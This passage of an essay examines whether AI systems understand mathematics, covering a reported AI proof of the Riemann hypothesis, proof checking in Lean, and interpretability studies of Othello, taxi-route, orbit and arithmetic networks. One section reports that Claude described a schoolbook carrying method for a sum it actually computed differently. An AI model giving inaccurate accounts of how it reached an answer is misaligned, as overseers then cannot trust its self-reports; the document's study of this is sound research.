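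De Toffoli and Duede argue that people should be able to understand and share proofs. They consider proofs special because a mathematician can in principle check one alone and believe the theorem without trusting anyone else. Historically, proving something new also meant understanding the ideas that make it true, and those ideas helped others make further progress. A computer can check a formal proof without providing any of these benefits.

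De Toffoli and Duede's account explains well why many mathematicians are dissatisfied, but it is less convincing as a reason to say that nobody has proved the hypothesis. They themselves observe that ordinary proofs contain gaps and small mistakes, and that the usual reason given for relying on them is that someone could turn them into complete formal proofs. A formal proof that passes every check already has this reliability. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls that mathematicians long ago accepted David Hilbert's definition of a proof, which doesn't mention readers and requires only that each statement be an axiom or follow from earlier statements.

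Whether people can follow how a system works also has no direct bearing on what the system understands. Nesterov gives the example of neural networks that beat grandmasters at chess, although nobody can look at the numbers inside them and explain what insight into chess they use. Such a network might understand a great deal that people cannot extract from it, or it might understand nothing. People are equally likely to fail to follow its reasoning in both cases, so their failure isn't evidence for either.

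### What mathematicians say about the systems

Many of the boldest claims about AI in mathematics are about performance. In *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, Yates (2026) thinks that AI has overtaken people in what may be the hardest kind of mental work. Scott Aaronson had already written in September that human mathematicians were "forevermore dethroned" as the main provers of theorems (quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?*, 2026). Someone could accept both claims and still doubt that the systems understand mathematics.

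McBurnett comes closer to crediting language models with understanding. He hopes the Riemann proof will persuade doubters that AI does more than autocomplete text. Alpöge goes further, crediting Claude with ideas that left him in awe.

The mathematician Idrissi (2026), in *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, uses language models to find proofs and counterexamples, but has seen little sign that they can build a theory over a long period or decide which results a paper should be organised around. He finds that they spend paragraphs explaining elementary details and mention the main point only in passing. If models can't tell which point matters, that is evidence that they don't grasp the whole. But Idrissi wrote this before the Riemann proof and about the models he had used, and mathematicians who understand their subject can also explain it badly.

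Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, doubts that proving theorems was ever a good measure of mathematical understanding. He says that one of his own best theorems took only a few pages to prove once he had the right definitions. The hard part was sensing that some such theorem should exist and inventing concepts that made it easy to state. A system that proves theorems in other people's terms may therefore lack the ability that Bessis values most. Mathematicians stated the Riemann hypothesis long ago, so proving it means working in other people's terms, although the proof itself may contain new concepts that nobody has yet extracted.

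### Search with a proof checker

Even if a system found these results without grasping any ideas, it could not have done so by proposing steps blindly and letting Lean reject the bad ones. If a proof takes 100 steps, with ten possible moves at each, there are 10¹⁰⁰ routes to try, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

A system that has learned which moves tend to work has a better chance, but that chance can still be tiny. If it picks a suitable move half the time, it will get all 100 steps right about once in 10³⁰ attempts. But if it first divides the proof into ten lemmas (intermediate results) of ten steps each, it will prove each lemma about once in 1,024 attempts. It can keep every lemma that Lean accepts, so it needs only about 10,000 attempts in all.

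The proof checker Lean can confirm that a lemma is true, but it does not divide a proof into lemmas or confirm that a lemma will help prove the theorem. Endless true lemmas would not help. If a system grasps the ideas of a proof, this should therefore show more in its choice of lemmas than in the correctness of its steps.

A checker helps a system produce a correct proof by identifying the lines that fail, which the system can then repair. If a system made an error in only one line in a million, independently of the others, its chance of writing 17 million lines without an error would be about 1 in 24 million. No system is therefore likely to have written the Riemann proof correctly in one pass. The limit on long chains of steps that looked serious in 2023 matters much less for a system that can find and repair its errors.

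Epstein would probably have explained the choice of lemmas differently. Each stage of a proof might resemble stages of earlier proofs, and the system might reuse the moves that worked there without any view of the whole proof. This seems plausible for routine parts of a proof, but less so for a problem that mathematicians had failed to solve for more than 150 years, because they had presumably tried the moves that worked in similar places. If resemblance did guide the system to the right lemmas, it must have been resemblance in what the ideas can be used to do, and a defender of the ability-based account could reasonably call recognizing it a grasp of the ideas.

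The Jacobian counterexample is weaker evidence of understanding than the Riemann proof. A long proof requires many choices that fit together, but a single well-guided guess might have produced the counterexample, even if brute force would not have. The guesser would not need to know why it worked.

It is also unclear which system deserves the credit. Alpöge chose the simpler setting and steered Claude towards the right problem, and the code builds on Mathlib, a large library of mathematics that people have written in Lean. An earlier result suggests that Claude could contribute ideas with less guidance. In August, Anthropic announced that Claude had been asked to prove the hypothesis and had failed, but had found a new partial result in the attempt by extending mathematicians' earlier ideas.

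### Evidence that would tell

The proof's length reveals little about whether Claude wandered towards the result, as Cook and Fowler's pigeon did when it pushed a box nearly six metres. Landymore reports that Alpöge made the code long partly because he found it funny. Alpöge expects others to simplify the argument massively. If Claude itself could reduce the 60,000 pages to a few central ideas from which a specialist could reconstruct the rest, it would show that it knows which parts matter. Merely deleting lines would not show this, because a program could do that by removing one line at a time and checking whether the proof still works.

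A full record of the work would also help, because it would show how many proposals Claude made for each one that succeeded, and which of the important choices Alpöge made. Guided search without any grasp of the ideas would be a poor explanation if one proposal in three succeeded, but a much more plausible one if only one in 100,000 did.

Mathematicians could also set a transfer test. They know of functions that share much of the zeta function's symmetry but do not satisfy the Riemann hypothesis, so the proof must fail for them at some step. Someone who understands why the theorem holds should be able to say in advance which step that is and which property of the zeta function it relies on. A system that relied on trial and error with a proof checker would have much more trouble, because an unsuccessful search for a proof doesn't show why no proof exists.

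## What looking inside a model adds

Mathematicians can test Claude's grasp of a proof by asking it questions, but its developers can also examine the numbers it computes while producing an answer. If LOOK-UP and EQUATION gave identical answers for every whole number of seconds, a tester who could ask only about whole seconds would have to look inside them to tell the table from the formula.

Language models raise the same problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) points out that a lookup table can reproduce any finite function that a system computes using representations. Shieber's calculation rules out a complete table for a long conversation, but a large model can memorise a lot, perhaps enough to pass some tests.

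### Probes and interventions

As a network processes an input, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, known as its internal activity. A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read some property of the situation from this list. In the simplest kind, a linear probe, they calculate

score = w · x + b,

where x is the list of numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each number, and b is a constant. A positive score means that the property is present. Researchers choose w and b to fit labelled examples, then try the probe on new ones.

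An accurate probe shows that the activity carries the information, but not that the network uses it. Similarly, the shadows in a photograph may reveal the time of day even if the photographer never noticed them. Researchers therefore also try interventions, which change the activity while the network is running. If they make the activity encode a different situation and the output then suits that situation, the network must be relying on what they changed. Interventions give stronger evidence than probes for the same reason that controlled experiments give stronger evidence of causes than correlations do.

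### A network trained on Othello moves

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who holds each square.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer network to predict the next move in Othello, using 20 million games of random legal moves. Each move was represented by an arbitrary symbol for the square played, and the network was never given the board or the rules. On new games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. The researchers also trained a network on data that excluded every game starting with a particular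 one of the four possible opening moves. Its error rate on the excluded games was 0.02%, so it had not simply memorised games.

The researchers then trained probes to read from the network whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes were wrong at least 20% of the time, not much better than the 27% or so on an untrained network. A slightly more complex probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time at the best layer, but still about 26% of the time on the untrained network. The comparison with the untrained network matters because a flexible enough probe might compute the board itself instead of reading it from the network.

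In each intervention, Li and colleagues chose a square and adjusted the network's activity until the probe read that square differently, for example as black instead of white. They then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed. If the encoding played no part in the predictions, changing it would have made no difference, and the network would have averaged 2.68 errors per position. It averaged 0.12. In a second set of 1,000 positions, the altered boards could not occur in any legal game, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Such positions never appeared in training, so the network was evidently using the encoded board to work out which moves were legal.

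*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) explains why the linear probes had failed. The network encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. Linear probes for black failed because a black disc switches between "mine" and "yours" every turn. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" read the board almost perfectly. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) found that seven language models trained on Othello learned very similar features of the board.

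The network also uses narrower rules. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes one that updates particular squares only when a player has just moved to A4 and certain neighbouring squares are occupied. Other parts of the network track how far the game has progressed and favour edge squares in its later stages. In the last few moves, the network seems to rely less on its encoding of the board, perhaps because simple rules are enough when few empty squares remain.

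### A street map that looked impossible

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues trained networks on taxi routes through a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of a start, a destination and a series of directions such as "N" or "SW". One network was trained on the shortest routes and another on random walks. Both produced a legal next turn almost every time, and 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

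The researchers then tested whether the networks treated two routes alike when both led to the same intersection and had the same destination, since the same continuations are legal after both. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the shortest-route network scored 0.10 and the random-walk network 0.50. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the random-walk network's routes, adding false streets only when a route forced them to. The map included streets that were supposed to run northwest but went east, and others that would have needed flyovers. When the researchers put random errors into correct routes as often as the network made them, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the networks were very far from recovering the true street map.

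This was a conclusion about the inside of the network, but the impossible map came entirely from its outputs. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the internal activity of the random-walk network and found a map that was largely accurate. They could identify 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also tested whether the network used this information:

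1. They placed the taxi at an intersection one move from its destination.
2. They changed the activity so that it encoded a different intersection, also one move from the destination but in another direction.
3. They checked whether the network chose the move that would be correct from the second intersection.

It did so in 93% of 200 cases. It never did so without the change, and it did so in only 8% of cases when the researchers used randomly chosen intersections instead.

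The network made illegal turns mainly because it lost track of the taxi's position. It encodes thousands of intersections in a space with far fewer dimensions, so their encodings overlap. If the signal for the taxi's true position weakens, the network can act on the encoding of another intersection and choose a turn that is legal only there. This happens especially when a taxi has made many moves and is still far from its destination, a situation that was very rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a harder test with frequent detours, the share rose only from 63.1% to 71.9%.

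The original conclusion is much better supported for the network trained on shortest routes. The last row of the table gives the share of routes that stayed legal when the researchers replaced 10% of the network's turns with the legal turn it ranked lowest.

| | Trained on shortest routes | Trained on random walks |
|---|---|---|
| Legal next turns | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| Intersections identified with at least 90% accuracy | 12.7% | 99.6% |
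| Streets that a probe could recover | 23.5% | 89.2% |
| Routes that stayed legal despite detours | 6% | 100% |

The first network is better for finding the shortest way across Manhattan, although the second, trained on random walks, has a much better map. Random walks visit places that efficient routes avoid, which may be why the second network learned more about the streets. Vafa and colleagues found a similar contrast in Othello, where a network trained on random games handled unexpected moves almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately.

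### Orbits without gravity

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler could predict the positions of planets from the fact that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between the planet and the Sun,

F ∝ m₁m₂ ÷ r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits also learns this law. They trained a network with 109 million weights on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² (a measure of fit on which 1 is the maximum) above 0.9999.

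They trained the network further to predict forces, then used a program to search for the formula that best described its predictions. The program found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), in which the force doesn't depend on the distance between the planet and the Sun. When they gave a comparison model the planets' true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the correct law every time.

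This transfer test could not show why the network failed. *From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) identifies a likely cause in the way the network received its data. Its designers had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and represented each interval by an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn which intervals were next to each other. It had learned this only roughly, and calculating the force requires accurate distances.

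Liu and colleagues trained new networks on ordinary numerical coordinates, adding some noise to make the networks more stable. A network that could use the last 100 positions learned something like Kepler's account. Linear probes recovered the dimensions of the ellipse from it almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) but the force less well (about 0.9). A network that could use only the last two positions learned something like Newton's account, and probes recovered the force almost perfectly (0.999) but the ellipse less well.

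The network with Kepler's account predicted better, because a curve fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. Dr Benchmark would therefore prefer it. Liu and colleagues prefer Newton's account as a form of scientific understanding, and speculate that it would work better in situations unlike those in training. That is plausible, but they used only probes, so their evidence that the networks rely on these quantities is weaker than the evidence from Othello.

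### Several methods for one sum

The small network that learned to add by rotating around circles relied on a single general procedure. Large language models combine several methods. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", many neurons that each respond to a narrow pattern, such as an answer within a certain range. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026), removing these neurons badly damages a model's arithmetic but leaves many of its other abilities largely intact. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that models also add by more general methods related to the small network's rotations.

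Knowing the method can help a tester predict mistakes. A language model writes a sum from left to right, so it has to anticipate any carrying. *The Lookahead Limitation* (2025) presents evidence that models look only one digit ahead. In 147 + 255, the hundreds add up to 3 and the tens to 9, which suggests nothing to carry. But the units add up to 12, which raises the tens to 10 and the hundreds to 4, so the answer is 402. A model that looks only one digit ahead would begin with a 3. It could still get most sums right, because one carry seldom causes another.

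In Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), researchers followed the activity inside Claude 3.5 as it added 36 and 59. One set of pathways estimated the answer at around 92, while others computed the last digit, 5. Together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

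Claude had probably learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and had separately learned to add by predicting text. Piaget's youngest subjects similarly moved a lever correctly and gave a false account of how their hands had moved. One sum is enough to show that a model can answer correctly and give a sensible explanation that doesn't describe how it got the answer, though not how often its explanations are wrong. Researchers who ask a model for its rules, as Erlwanger asked Benny, therefore need independent evidence that it follows them.

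### Three kinds of machine understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use such findings to argue that machines can have different kinds of understanding, each based on a different kind of internal organisation.

A model has conceptual understanding when it connects many descriptions of one thing. Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, had a pattern of activity that appeared in response to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and pictures of it. When researchers held this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked about the model's physical form, the model answered that it was the bridge.

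The second, state-of-the-world understanding, involves connecting concepts into facts and tracking those facts as they change. The Othello network does this when it updates its internal representation of the board. The third is principled understanding, in which a general procedure replaces separate cases. The main example is the modular addition network.

Beckmann and Queloz describe language models as a "motley mix" of mechanisms and ask which ones carry out a particular task, rather than assigning a whole model to one of these levels. In one experiment they cite, researchers removed the weights that mattered only for a few kinds of input. The model became worse at reciting memorised passages and answering factual questions from memory, but its logical reasoning largely survived. Poor mechanisms can also interfere with good ones. Some models contain a procedure that correctly assesses whether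 an argument is valid, but are still less likely to accept a valid argument if its premises are absurd. Beckmann and Queloz conclude that people should not trust a model's successes as they would those of a person who relies on a few unifying principles.

Distinguishing levels of understanding is more useful than a single verdict on whether AI understands, because it can explain why the same model does well on one question and badly on the next. The third level seems too generous, though. A pocket calculator has a general procedure for addition, and few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz could reply that the network discovered its procedure, whereas an engineer built the calculator's. But then understanding would depend partly on how a system got its procedure, as well as on its internal organisation. They could also require a wider range of abilities, such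 as using the principle to solve a different kind of problem, but the modular addition network has not been shown to do this.

### How far the evidence reaches

Probes can find information that a network does not use. Beckmann and colleagues could read the latitude and longitude of Manhattan's intersections from the random-walk network with an R² of 0.988, but they did not show that the network uses these coordinates to navigate. A large intervention may push a network into a state that it would never reach by itself, so researchers compare the intervention's effect with that of random changes of the same size.

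A probe that finds nothing is weak evidence too. The first linear probes of the Othello network failed because the researchers looked for black and white instead of "mine" and "yours". Results also depend on the method used to read the network. Vafa and colleagues' probe located the taxi in 91% of cases in the shortest-route network, but Beckmann and colleagues, using a different method, could reliably identify few of that network's intersections.

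Researchers knew what to look for in these networks because they knew the rules of Othello and had a map of Manhattan. Nobody can yet state the central ideas in Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so nobody can train a probe to find them. Even for arithmetic, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* lists neurons that affect a model's answers but fit no rule the researchers could recognise. These neurons may follow rules people haven't thought of.

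Researchers must also decide which structures inside a model count as understanding. In Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study, some networks that were trained further to reconstruct Othello boards often got the board wrong but the set of legal moves right. The researchers took this as a sign that the networks recover only as much of the board as they need. The random-walk taxi network similarly uses similar encodings for intersections that have the same legal turns. Beckmann and colleagues found that this grouping coexists with an accurate map and makes the network more reliable, because when the network confuses two intersections, the turn it chooses is more likely to be legal anyway. A system that groups situations by the actions they allow may therefore still have a model of the world.

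On an ability-based account, a system with a perfect record understands the task, however it works inside. But real records are incomplete, and internal evidence can help a tester predict where a system will fail. For instance, if a model checks only one digit ahead for carries, its high score on ordinary sums is a poor guide to how it will do on sums where one carry causes another.

Chen and colleagues ask whether model-based accounts implicitly rely on ability when they require a world model to guide behaviour. To some extent they do, since the only way an intervention shows that a structure matters is through its effect on what the system does. Model-based and ability-based accounts still differ on the random-walk taxi network. On a model-based account, it may understand the layout of Manhattan very well and merely be bad at keeping track of where it is, whereas on an ability-based account,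 every wrong turn it would make on a long detour is a gap in its understanding of the streets.
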